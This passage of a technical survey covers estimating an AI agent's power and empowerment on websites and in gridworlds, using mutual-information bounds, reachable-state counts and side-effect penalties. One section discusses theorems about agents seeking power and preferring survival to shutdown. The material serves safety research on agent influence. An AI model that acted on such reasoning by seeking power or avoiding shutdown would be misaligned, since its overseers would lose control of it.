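Turner's bound also applies to success rates if the tasks are independent draws from the distribution of interest. With 50 tasks, as in the airline part of τ-bench, the error can reach 19 percentage points at 95% confidence. The three models that Song and colleagues tested on those tasks had pass rates between 28% and 34%, so they differed by much less than the possible error. Testing all models on the same tasks makes comparisons between them more precise than the bound suggests, but it doesn't make the tasks more representative.

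Generated goals should be checked for duplicates and omissions. Ten wordings of one request would give it ten times the weight of a request that appears once. A model that writes goals after seeing only the ordinary pages of a site may leave out goals that involve the administrator's settings, so the estimate would miss the power those settings give. Because the distribution of goals can't be written as a formula, a report should include the prompt and the full list of goals.

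### The objection to "most reward functions"

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* are meant to avoid the choice of a single reward distribution. They apply to any distribution and compare the versions of it produced by shuffling the rewards among the states in every possible way. If one state offers a relabelled copy of everything a second state offers, the first has more POWER under at least as many shuffles as the second does. In this sense, the logged-in page has at least as much POWER as the logged-out page for "most" reward functions.

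Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that such counts are weak evidence of what a real agent will do, because an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad's example is a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime but doesn't make a crime much more likely.

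This objection seems right about predictions based on counting alone. It is weaker against POWER as a measurement, because an average over stated goals isn't a prediction of which goal an agent has. Tarsney also doesn't claim that future AI systems will have random goals. Predictions about a particular agent require evidence about its training and behaviour.

Thorstad's other main example also affects the measurement. Suppose designers replace an agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems favour entering it over staying active. Thorstad argues that defenders must then either accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which makes the danger easy to remove, or say that agents would value all its states about equally, which gives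 up the counting argument.

The same trick works on the logged-out page. If the site splits its help page into 20 topic pages, with a button for each, the logged-out page has 21 possible end pages and a POWER of 21/22, or 0.95. That is well above the logged-in page's 0.8, although few users would consider the split an improvement. An evaluator's best reply is to take Thorstad's second option. If goals depend on features that the topic pages share, splitting the help page adds almost nothing. This makes the measurement more sensible, but the evaluator has to judge which differences matter and can't do that by counting reward functions.

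Some comparisons don't need the judgment. Tarsney's strictest orderings compare the actual outcomes an agent can bring about, without relabelling them. He argues that, with some idealisation, an agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it, by doing nothing. Survival then offers every option that shutdown does, and usually more. If an active agent can also count sheep, entering Dreamland only removes options, however many sheep-counting states the designers add.

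## Estimating empowerment with variational and contrastive bounds

An evaluator doesn't know a website's transition probabilities, so it has to estimate empowerment from samples, each made up of a state, an action and a later state. Several methods train neural networks on such samples. Most of them produce a lower bound on the true mutual information, so their estimates can exceed it only through sampling error.

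### Predicting the action from the later state

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can write it in terms of uncertainty about the action instead of the outcome:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s)$$

An evaluator who picks the actions at random knows the first term exactly. The second term depends on $p(a\mid s,s')$, the true probability that the action was $a$ if the agent started in $s$ and ended in $s'$. We don't know this probability, but we can train a network, called a decoder, to output its own version $q(a\mid s,s')$. For any decoder,

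$$H(A\mid S',s) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A\mid s,S')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

where $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. Leaving it out therefore gives a lower bound:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\ge\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A\mid s,S')\big]$$

David Barber and Felix Agakov published this bound in 2003, and most later methods build on it.

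Suppose each button on the logged-in page opens its own page 70% of the time and each of the other three pages 10% of the time. If an evaluator presses all four equally often, $H(A)$ is 2 bits and the mutual information is 0.64 bits. A decoder reaches this value if it assigns 70% probability to the button that usually opens the observed page and 10% to each of the others. A decoder that assigns 97% and 1% instead has the same top guess for every page, but its overconfidence lowers the bound to −0.02 bits, which makes the bound useless.

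The evaluator also has to test the decoder on samples kept out of its training, because a network can memorise which action went with which page. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the evaluator must know the entropy $H(A\mid s)$ as well. This is difficult for a language model agent that reasons before it acts, because the model's token probabilities give the chance of an action after one particular piece of reasoning, not the chance averaged over all the reasoning the model might have produced. An evaluator can estimate the entropy by running the agent many times in the same state, but the resulting empowerment estimate is no longer a guaranteed bound.

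### Searching for the best actions

The bound holds for any action distribution the evaluator used. To approach the maximum over these distributions, Mohamed and Rezende alternate between two steps.

1. Carry out plans drawn from the current distribution $\omega(a\mid s)$, and train the decoder on the results.
2. For each plan, find $u(s,a)$, the average of $\log_2 q(a\mid s,S')$ after that plan. Change the plan's probability to $2^{u(s,a)}/Z(s)$, where $Z(s)$ is the sum of $2^{u(s,a)}$ over all plans.

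The estimate of empowerment is $\log_2 Z(s)$. On the logged-out page with all buttons equally likely, a perfect decoder gives the help button probability 1 after the help page and each error button probability 1/3 after the error page. So $Z = 1 + 3 \times \tfrac13 = 2$, and the estimate is 1 bit, which equals the capacity. The new probabilities are 1/2 for the help button and 1/6 for each error button, the same as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, because the two methods are identical when the decoder is exact.

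Summing over every plan to compute $Z$ is infeasible when plans are long, so Mohamed and Rezende's decoder predicts a plan one action at a time. For ten clicks among 50 elements, it outputs ten lists of 50 probabilities instead of one list of $10^{17}$. A second network approximates $\omega$, and a third learns $\log Z(s)$ by regression, so a single pass through it estimates the empowerment of a state. This estimate isn't a bound, because the regression can err in either direction, although the method behind it is based on one.

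Their objective also multiplies the entropy of the actions by $1/\beta$ to keep the distribution from spreading without limit, so the result equals the mutual information bound only at $\beta = 1$. On the logged-out page, with everything else exact, the result would be 0.5 bits at $\beta = 2$ and 2.9 bits at $\beta = 1/2$, because duplicate buttons count again at the lower $\beta$.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in grids of up to 400 squares, using five-step plans and 20-by-20-pixel images as observations. In a grid with two rooms, the correlation was 1.00 and the $R^2$ was 0.90. If $R^2$ measures direct agreement, the method probably ranked the squares almost perfectly but shifted or stretched the values. They also tested the method in environments with flowing lava, pushable boxes and a pursuing predator, where the agents behaved sensibly but there were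 no exact values for comparison.

### From fixed plans to policies that react

Mohamed and Rezende's plans are open-loop. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a grid to show how badly such plans can underestimate control. The grid has two kinds of square, arranged like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one kind, and only up and down on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap that it rarely escapes. Correct moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't look soon loses track of which kind of square it is on. They computed the exact open-loop empowerment for plans of one to six steps, and in the open area it fell as the plans got longer. They say that empowerment grows with the square of the number of steps for an agent that looks.

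Their solution is to replace plans with options, which are policies that run until they choose to stop. The agent draws an option $\Omega$ at random, follows it to a final state $s_f$, and receives the reward

$$r = \log q(\Omega\mid s_0,s_f) - \log p(\Omega\mid s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The average of this reward is the Barber–Agakov bound, with the option in place of the action. The reward is high if the decoder can tell from the final state which option the agent followed, so each option learns to end somewhere different. With 30 equally likely options, the bound can't exceed $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits.

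This version was hard to train. It worked with simple linear functions and a small set of options but failed with neural networks until Gregor and colleagues held the reward fixed while updating the policy, and held the policy fixed while updating the reward. With continuous options, only some runs succeeded. The method also discouraged exploration. The decoder predicts poorly in places the agent has never visited, so the agent receives a low reward for going there and learns to stay away.

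A second algorithm avoids some of this by predicting the agent's ordinary actions. One network picks each action, and another, which also receives the final observation, predicts it. In grids where a random push follows every step, Gregor and colleagues compared this agent with one that couldn't see the intermediate states. The figures below are effective numbers of reachable states.

| Environment | Steps | Fixed plan | Reactive policy |
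|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 6 by 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest grid, the difference is 3.3 bits.

Another of their tests resembles a website whose wording changes at random. The agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could increase or decrease either digit, but the environment chose the handwriting. There were 60,000² possible pictures but only 100 states the agent could control, and the estimate was 99.5 states.

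### Two gaps between an estimate and empowerment

A variational estimate can fall short because the decoder is imperfect or because the actions aren't the best ones for the purpose:

$$\text{bound} \;\le\; I(A;S'\mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s)$$

Suppose an evaluator presses the four buttons of the logged-out page equally often. After the help page, the decoder assigns 90% probability to the help button. After the error page, it assigns 10% to the help button and 30% to each error button. The bound is then 0.66 bits. A perfect decoder would raise it to 0.81 bits, the mutual information for these presses. No decoder can add the remaining 0.19 bits needed to reach the capacity of 1 bit, because that requires pressing the help button more often.

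More training or a larger network can close the decoder's gap. Closing the other gap requires new data from different actions, but that gap doesn't need to be closed if the aim is to estimate effective empowerment.

Both gaps make the estimate too low, which is a problem for anyone trying to show that an agent has little influence. A bound of 0.1 bits is compatible with a true value of 5. Ruling out a high value takes an upper bound, and Poole and colleagues describe one that requires the outcome probabilities $p(s'\mid a)$:

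$$I(A;S') \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p(a)}\big[D\big(p(s'\mid a)\,\|\,q(s')\big)\big]$$

Here $q(s')$ is any guess at how common each later state is. Replacing the average over actions with the maximum over actions also gives an upper bound on capacity. An evaluator could compute this bound in a simulator with known probabilities, but not on a live website.

### The Gaussian channel

For robots and other physical systems, one can avoid the search over action distributions by assuming a simple form for the effects of actions. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, use the model

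$$S' = G(s)\,A + \eta$$

where $A$ is a list of numbers describing a whole sequence of actions, $G(s)$ is a matrix that may depend on the starting state in any way, and $\eta$ is normally distributed noise. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the capacity has a known formula:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i p_i \le P}\; \frac12 \sum_i \log_2\!\big(1 + \sigma_i^2\,p_i\big)$$

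The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $G(s)$, which give the strength of the agent's influence in independent directions. The agent divides a total signal power $P$ among these directions, with $p_i$ going to the $i$-th. Without a limit on power, the capacity would be infinite.

The best way to divide the power among directions is called water-filling, because it matches how an amount $P$ of water would settle in a vessel whose floor has height $1/\sigma_i^2$ in direction $i$. The floor is lowest where the agent has the most influence, and the depth of the water in each direction is the power to use there. If the singular values are 2 and 1 and the total power is 1, the floor heights are 0.25 and 1, the water settles at a height of 1.125, and the depths are 0.875 and 0.125. The capacity is 1.17 bits, compared with 1.08 for an equal split.

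Zhao, Lu and colleagues print $\sigma_i$ where the standard result has $\sigma_i^2$, so the formula is worth checking before reusing the method. In this example, the printed formula would give 0.82 bits.

Few systems fit the model directly, so trained encoders map observations and action sequences to vectors that approximately fit it. Another network outputs the matrix $G$. Training penalises errors in reconstructing the original observations and actions and in predicting the encoded later state.

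The result is exact if the model is right, but it isn't a bound, so a wrong model can make it too high or too low. The method handles noise especially poorly, because training fits $G$ to the average effect of the actions and the capacity formula assumes the same noise everywhere. It gives the same empowerment to a calm part of a course and a windy one if the robot's actions have the same average effect in both. The model also suits web pages poorly because it assumes that actions vary continuously, as a motor's force does, and there is no action halfway between clicking two buttons.

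In a pendulum test, only this method consistently trained an agent to keep the pendulum upright, where empowerment is highest. Two variational methods, including Mohamed and Rezende's, did not do so consistently. This method's estimates also varied less between training runs. The comparison favours it somewhat because the "analytical" values used as the standard, like this method's estimates, come from a linear approximation with added Gaussian noise.

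### InfoNCE and its ceiling

An agent that types text has too many possible actions for a decoder to be easy to train, and the entropy of those actions is usually unknown. Contrastive estimators avoid both difficulties. They give a network a later state $s'$ and $K$ candidate actions. One candidate led to that state, and the other $K-1$ come from other samples. The network scores each candidate with a function $f(a,s')$. InfoNCE, the usual training objective, is

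$$I_{\text{NCE}} = \log_2 K + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{e^{f(a_1,s')}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(a_j,s')}}\right]$$

where $a_1$ is the true action. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct candidate.

This is the Barber–Agakov bound applied to a different guess. The unknown is now the position of the true action in the list, which has an entropy of $\log_2 K$ bits. $I_{\text{NCE}}$ is therefore at most the information that the list, together with the later state, provides about the position. This information equals

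$$I(A;S') - \mathbb{E}\big[D(\text{lists with one true action}\,\|\,\text{lists with none})\big]$$

and the divergence is never negative, so $I_{\text{NCE}}$ can't exceed $I(A;S')$. Aäron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced InfoNCE in 2018, and Poole and colleagues gave the first full proof that it is a lower bound.

$I_{\text{NCE}}$ also can't exceed $\log_2 K$, because a probability is at most 1 and its logarithm is therefore at most 0. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits, however strong the true influence and however many batches the evaluator collects.

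InfoNCE gives too low an estimate even when the true value doesn't exceed the ceiling. On the original logged-in page, where every button works, with $K = 4$, each of the three other candidates has a one-in-four chance of being the same button as the true one. When that happens, even a perfect network can't identify the correct candidate. This lowers the estimate by 0.68 bits on average, from 2 bits to 1.32. The estimate is 1.97 bits with 64 candidates and 1.99 with 256.

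Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, stress that InfoNCE never reaches the mutual information for any finite $K$. They also state an upper bound tighter than $\log_2 K$, under which a true value of 2 bits could give at most 1.19 bits at $K = 4$. The 1.32 bits on the logged-in page exceed this, so the tighter bound can't hold in general, and $\log_2 K$ is the one to rely on.

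Comparisons between situations become unreliable near the ceiling. Suppose one site lets a user choose among 1,024 pages (10 bits) and another among 4,096 (12 bits). With $K = 256$ candidates and a perfect network, InfoNCE gives 7.76 and 7.94 bits, so a difference of 2 bits shrinks to 0.18. Raising $K$ to 8,192 would increase the first estimate to about 9.9 bits.

Ryu and colleagues propose a correction, InfoNCE-anchor, which adds the answer "none of these candidates is the true one". In ordinary InfoNCE, adding the same number to every candidate's score for a given later state does not change the loss. Each state's scores therefore contain an arbitrary offset and can't be compared directly with those for other states. The extra answer removes the offset, so averaging the scores of true pairs estimates the mutual information. This estimate can exceed $\log_2 K$, but it is no longer a lower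 bound.

### Why a difference of bounds is not a bound

So far the starting state has been fixed. Website logs rarely contain the same state more than a few times, so contrastive methods usually pool samples from many states. A state and an action together then predict the later state partly because the state alone does. The effect of the action is the difference:

$$I(A;S^+\mid S) = I(S,A;S^+) - I(S;S^+)$$

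where $S^+$ is the later state. Myers and colleagues use contrastive representations for this purpose when they estimate effective empowerment. Networks turn the state with the action, the state alone, and the later state into vectors. The inner product of two vectors (the sum of their products, entry by entry) serves as the score. Ideally, the scores approximate

$$\log\frac{p(s^+\mid s,a)}{p(s^+)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{p(s^+\mid s)}{p(s^+)}$$

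Subtracting them cancels $p(s^+)$ and leaves $\log\,[\,p(s^+\mid s,a)/p(s^+\mid s)\,]$, which is how much the action changed the log-probability of the later state. Its average is the effective empowerment for one step. The method needs only logged data, and the networks can generalize between similar states.

If the two lower bounds fall short of the true values by $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, their difference is off by $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$, which can have either sign. It is a lower bound on the true difference only if $\varepsilon_2 \le \varepsilon_1$, and both errors are unknown.

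Suppose a site has 256 pages, visited equally often. Each has four buttons, pressed equally often, that open four pages no other page links to. The state and action together carry 10 bits about the next page, and the state alone carries 8, so the click adds 2 bits. With 256 candidates and perfect networks, InfoNCE estimates the first two quantities as 7.76 and 7.17 bits, which puts the influence of the click at 0.59 bits. InfoNCE cannot exceed 8 bits with 256 candidates, and this ceiling removes 70% of the click's measured influence even though 2 bits is far below it.

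Overestimating is just as easy. Suppose the buttons do nothing, and both true values are 5 bits. If the network with the action reaches 4.8 bits and the one without it reaches 4.5, the click appears to carry 0.3 bits. If the errors were swapped, the estimate would be −0.3 bits.

In *When Does Text Inform?*, Andrews and Mengaldo (2026) describe the same problem in forecasting, where they ask how much a written note adds to past measurements. They warn that the leftover error can be larger than the note's contribution when the measurements alone predict the outcome well. Web navigation is often like this, because much of the next page can be predicted from the current one, whatever the user clicks.

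An evaluator who can rerun the agent can avoid the subtraction. In each state, the evaluator samples $K-1$ further actions from the agent, without executing them, and uses them as the false candidates. All candidates then come from the same state, so InfoNCE directly bounds the information that the action adds.

### The sample-size theorem

A larger $K$ raises the ceiling of InfoNCE, but a more general limit remains. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes $N$ samples and returns a number. They require that, for every possible distribution, the number is at most the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. They prove that with at least 50 samples from any distribution, such a procedure returns no more than

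$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with a probability of at least 96%. In bits, the limit is about 20 for 100 samples, 34 for 10,000 and 47 for a million.

The proof uses the fact that outcomes much rarer than $1/N^2$ will almost never occur twice among $N$ samples. Replacing all of them with a set of outcomes whose size is proportional to $N^2$ therefore almost always leaves the pattern of repeats unchanged. The entropy of the new distribution is at most about $2\ln N$ plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A procedure that must not overestimate mutual information for the new distribution has to return a low number for the original too, because the samples don't distinguish the two.

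The theorem does not affect ordinary measurements of single clicks, which carry a few bits at most, but it rules out a guarantee of this kind for rich text actions. A string of 20 tokens can carry about 300 bits, and certifying that much influence would take around $10^{44}$ samples.

The theorem's limit applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution, but an evaluator who chooses the actions already knows part of the distribution. Suppose an agent types a random 40-bit code into a form in each of 100 runs, and a fixed decoder always reads the code correctly from the later state. With 99% confidence, the decoder's true success rate is at least 95.5%. The Barber–Agakov bound then guarantees at least 37.9 bits, well above the theorem's limit for 100 samples. Runs with randomly assigned actions or instructions therefore support much stronger guarantees than the same number of runs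 from ordinary logs.

McAllester and Stratos also suggest using an estimate that isn't guaranteed to be a bound in either direction. They train one model to predict $X$ and another to predict $X$ from $Y$, then subtract the second model's average prediction error from the first's, measured in nats or bits. In their tests, this difference of entropies was far more accurate for large values. When the true value was 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2, while InfoNCE with batches of 128 gave 4.85, the highest value it can give at that batch size.

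They then applied it to text and estimated that pairs of related news articles shared 120 bits of information and English–German translation pairs shared 55 bits. When they shuffled the pairs, so that the true value was about zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. An error of that size is small compared with 120 bits, but it would be much larger than the effect of a click.

### Recent tests on images and text

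Measuring an estimator's error requires data whose true mutual information is known. A common way to make such data is to pair items that share only a label, such as two pictures of the same digit or two film reviews with the same verdict.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared seven estimators in this way and on artificial distributions. No estimator was best on every test. Compressing the data first often gave the largest improvement. On photographs reduced to 16 numbers each, InfoNCE was off by at most 0.03 nats for true values of up to 2.3. On uncompressed images of digits, it didn't finish within the time limit. MINE, an older estimator that also scores true and shuffled pairs, was off by up to 0.40 nats on the uncompressed digits and failed completely on uncompressed photographs.

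For low-dimensional data, the estimators that needed the least computation were often the best. One of them, KSG, uses distances between neighbouring samples and no neural network. It was accurate to 0.01 nats on the 16-number photographs but didn't finish on versions with 512 numbers. The variational estimators, including InfoNCE, stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the mutual information was low. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) similarly found that about 512 samples were enough to detect the digit shared by two noisy images of 784 pixels each. The number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the shared information rather than the size of each observation.

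These results support estimating empowerment from embeddings of web pages instead of raw text. However, the shared information in the tests was the class of the image, which image embeddings tend to preserve. If a web page's embedding omitted the fact that the user has administrator rights, the estimate would be precise but would measure the wrong quantity.

The ranking of methods on text depends on the embedding. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) used film reviews and two language models. It proposes VCE, a method that first models each variable separately and then models the dependence between them.

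| Embedding | True value (approx.) | InfoNCE | MINE | VCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 2.1 | 1.64 | 1.83 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| BERT | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.22 |
| BERT | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The InfoNCE estimate was too low in every row, by 5% to 22%. If that percentage differs between two agents because their pages are worded differently, the estimates could rank the agents in the wrong order.

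Ryu and colleagues also tested estimators on reviews, as well as on images and Gaussian data, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits and batches of 64. Of the estimators they tried, InfoNCE-anchor followed the true values most closely, including values above 6 bits, the highest estimate ordinary InfoNCE can give with that batch size.

Andrews and Mengaldo's test comes closest to the subtraction that effective empowerment requires. They attached correct, incorrect or irrelevant notes to 1,279 points of an artificial signal and estimated how much information each kind of note added to the signal's own past. All six estimators scored the correct notes highest. The incorrect notes were also informative, since a forecaster could often do well by expecting the opposite, but KSG scored them almost the same as the irrelevant ones. KSG also returned negative values when they used too many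 numbers to describe each note.

These benchmarks show which estimators can recover a shared label or a useful hint from text, but none of them contains actions and their consequences. A click may change a page much less than a verdict affects the wording of a review.

### Methods compared

| Method | What it needs | Which way it errs | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber–Agakov bound | Known action probabilities and a decoder | Low, apart from sampling error | Basis of the next two methods |
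| Mohamed and Rezende: search over fixed plans | New runs with changing plans | Bound low at $\beta = 1$; quick reading either way | Grids of up to 400 squares, against exact values |
| Gregor and colleagues: reactive policies | Long training in the environment | Usually low, especially if training fails | Noisy grids; digit pictures with 100 controllable states |
| Gaussian channel | Continuous actions with roughly linear effects; assumed noise and power limit | Either way | Pendulum and a simulated hopping robot |
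| InfoNCE | True and shuffled pairs | Low, and never above $\log_2 K$ | Compressed images and text with a few bits of shared information |
| InfoNCE-anchor | The same pairs | Either way | Images and review text, up to 10 bits |
| Difference of two contrastive estimates | Logs from many states | Either way, sometimes below zero | A small grid, in the tests by Song and colleagues |
| Difference of entropies | Two good predictive models | Either way | Gaussian data above 100 nats; plausible values for paired texts |

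## Counting reachable states and other cheap substitutes

Counting reachable states takes only a search, without the trained network and large set of runs that the estimators above need. In a deterministic environment, the search gives the exact answer.

Suppose an agent chooses from a set of plans, each of which leads to one certain end state, and let $N$ be the number of different end states. Knowing the plan leaves no uncertainty about the end state, so $H(S'|A) = 0$ and

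$$I(A;S') = H(S') \le \log_2 N$$

The inequality holds because the entropy of $N$ outcomes can't exceed $\log_2 N$. The agent reaches this limit by keeping one plan for each end state and using those $N$ plans equally often. Empowerment is therefore exactly $\log_2 N$.

The count has to cover the same plans as the empowerment calculation. Standard empowerment is calculated from the state after exactly $n$ steps, while a count usually includes states the agent reaches earlier. On an open grid, an agent that must move one square at every step can be on 9 squares after exactly two steps (3.17 bits), but it can reach 13 within two steps (3.70 bits). If the agent can also wait, both counts are 13.

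When transitions are random, $H(S'|A)$ is no longer zero, and the count leaves it out. On the advert page, this term accounts for all 3 bits. The count also gives every possible outcome equal weight, however unlikely, so a server error that appears once in a million clicks adds as much as a page the user can open at will.

The inequality still holds, so the logarithm of a complete count is an upper bound on empowerment, which most of the estimators in the previous section can't provide. If an agent can reach only 12 states from a page, its empowerment there is at most 3.6 bits, whatever the probabilities. A count from logs or random runs may miss states, so its logarithm isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. If a page has 50 clickable elements and only one particular sequence of five clicks opens the settings, the chance that any of 1,000 random runs opens them is about three in a million.

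### Why people count options

Counting reachable states takes little computation because a search tries each action once in each state instead of trying every plan. In the 10-by-10 maze, 500 trials are enough to map every move, and the map gives the count for any starting square and horizon. Counting also requires no goals or probabilities.

There is a theoretical argument for it too. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

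- All sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them ranks higher.

Any transitive ranking of finite sets that satisfies all three axioms must rank them by size. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) proves this by induction, and small sets illustrate the argument. The sets $\{a\}$ and $\{c\}$ rank equally by the first axiom, so adding $b$ to both makes $\{a,b\}$ rank equally with $\{b,c\}$. Similarly, $\{b\}$ ranks equally with $\{d\}$, so $\{b,c\}$ ranks equally with $\{c,d\}$. All pairs therefore rank equally. By the second axiom, $\{a,b\}$ ranks above $\{a\}$, and adding $c$ to both shows that a set of three ranks above a pair.

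Pattanaik and Xu called their result naive. Empowerment gives the same ranking in a deterministic world, so objections to the axioms apply to empowerment as well.

### Near-duplicates and worthless options

The best-known objection is that near-duplicates count in full. *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) gives the example of a traveller who may have no less freedom with only a blue car than with only a train. If we add a red car to both sets, the third axiom implies that a choice between two cars offers as much freedom as a choice between a car and a train, which is hard to accept. Counting states on a website raises the same problem, because two wordings of one error message count as two states.

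Some replies weigh options by how much they differ. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups. This amounts to a state abstraction, and someone still has to decide what counts as similar. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe instead give each attribute a value and add up the values of the attributes that occur in the set. If road travel and rail travel are worth 1 each and each colour is worth 0.1, the two cars score 1.2, and the red car and the train score 2.1.

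Numerical values like these are hard to justify, so Bervoets and Gravel use only a ranking of pairs of options from most to least different. Their rule compares two sets by the most different pair in each. In their example, walking and the train offer as much diversity as walking, the train, a car and a bike together, which they call the rule's biggest weakness. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, examined several distance measures for a freedom ranking that ignores preferences, and found that each led to an impossibility result.

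Other replies weigh options by value. Amartya Sen objected that the first axiom gives a person whose only option is to hop home on one leg as much freedom as a person whose only option is to walk home. Barberà and colleagues describe an approach by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden in which a new option adds freedom only if some reasonable person in the agent's position would prefer it to everything already in the set.

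That principle conflicts with the first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a working report to an error page. Under the principle, adding the report to a set containing only the error page increases freedom, while adding the error page to a set containing only the report does not. The report alone must then offer more freedom than the error page alone, but the first axiom makes them equal. An evaluator who wants to discount worthless states in this way has to give up the axiom.

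Judging options by value doesn't necessarily remove duplicates. Pattanaik and Xu later studied a count of the options that are best, or tied for best, under at least one reasonable preference. If nobody cares about the colour of a car, a red car and a blue car tie for best among people who like driving, so both count. A weighted sum of options has the same problem, because the red car's weight is the same whether or not the blue car is available. Bervoets and Gravel combine the two kinds of reply by applying their diversity rule only to options that are best under some reasonable preference.

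### Relative reachability

A count also ignores which states are reachable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, keep this information. They wanted to penalise an agent for closing off options, so they compare its current state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

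$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount rate. At $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all states:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

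In a deterministic world with $\gamma_r = 1$, this is the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The number of reachable states and the agent's empowerment could both stay the same, but relative reachability includes the loss of the sushi.

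The measure also handles chance better than a count does. Each of the eight adverts has a reachability of 1/8, so together they count as much as one page that the user can open with certainty. However, the measure ignores gains in reachability, and it weights every state equally, so duplicates still count in full.

A penalty that takes less compute depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid where a box blocks the way. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer path, the box stays movable. Neither push is fully reversible, so the penalty was the same for both and the agent took the shorter path. With relative reachability, it took the longer one.

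The full measure requires the reachability of every state from every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states, as Turner and colleagues point out. The 500 states of the taxi problem make 250,000 pairs, and the shop's billion states make about $10^{18}$. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact form intractable beyond gridworlds. In their experiments, they started by treating all states as unreachable from each other and added connections as the agent discovered them, so a route the agent never tried would not count.

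They suggest using a set of representative states and giving more weight to states that people care about. If an evaluator samples the states at random, the bound for POWER also applies, because each loss lies between 0 and 1. Sampling 738 states then keeps the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence. In the shop, though, an action that cuts off ten million states changes the average by only about 0.01. Attainable utility preservation avoids the pairs by using a few reward functions instead of all states.

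### The spread of end states

In continuous worlds, almost every run ends in a different state, so counting end states no longer works. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) replace the count with variance. They simulate several runs of random actions from the current state and compute how widely their end states are spread. They needed a fast estimate because they were training an assistant while people used it.

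Variance is clearly linked to empowerment in one simple case, where the end state is a single number equal to a normally distributed action plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The mutual information between the action and the end state is then half the base-2 logarithm of the end state's variance. Du and colleagues therefore assume that the noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. Without this assumption, a high variance could reflect noise, such as gusts of wind, rather than the agent's choices.

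The spread also doesn't measure the number of options. Suppose one agent can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line, while another can reach every whole number from 0 to 10. If all reachable positions are equally likely, the variance is 25 for the first agent and 10 for the second. The first agent scores higher, though its empowerment is 1 bit and the second agent's is about 3.5 bits.

Du and colleagues compared variance with counting in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. An assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know the person's goal. The count was the logarithm of the number of different end states in 1,000 sampled runs.

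| Assistant's objective | Trapped in a corner: success, mean steps | Trapped in the centre: success, mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Count of end states | 100%, 5.2 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Variance of end states | 99%, 8.8 | 100%, 6.7 |
| Inferred goal, two candidates including the true one | 100%, 4.4 | 100%, 2.6 |
| Inferred goal, two candidates without the true one | 92%, 4.5 | 55%, 3.3 |

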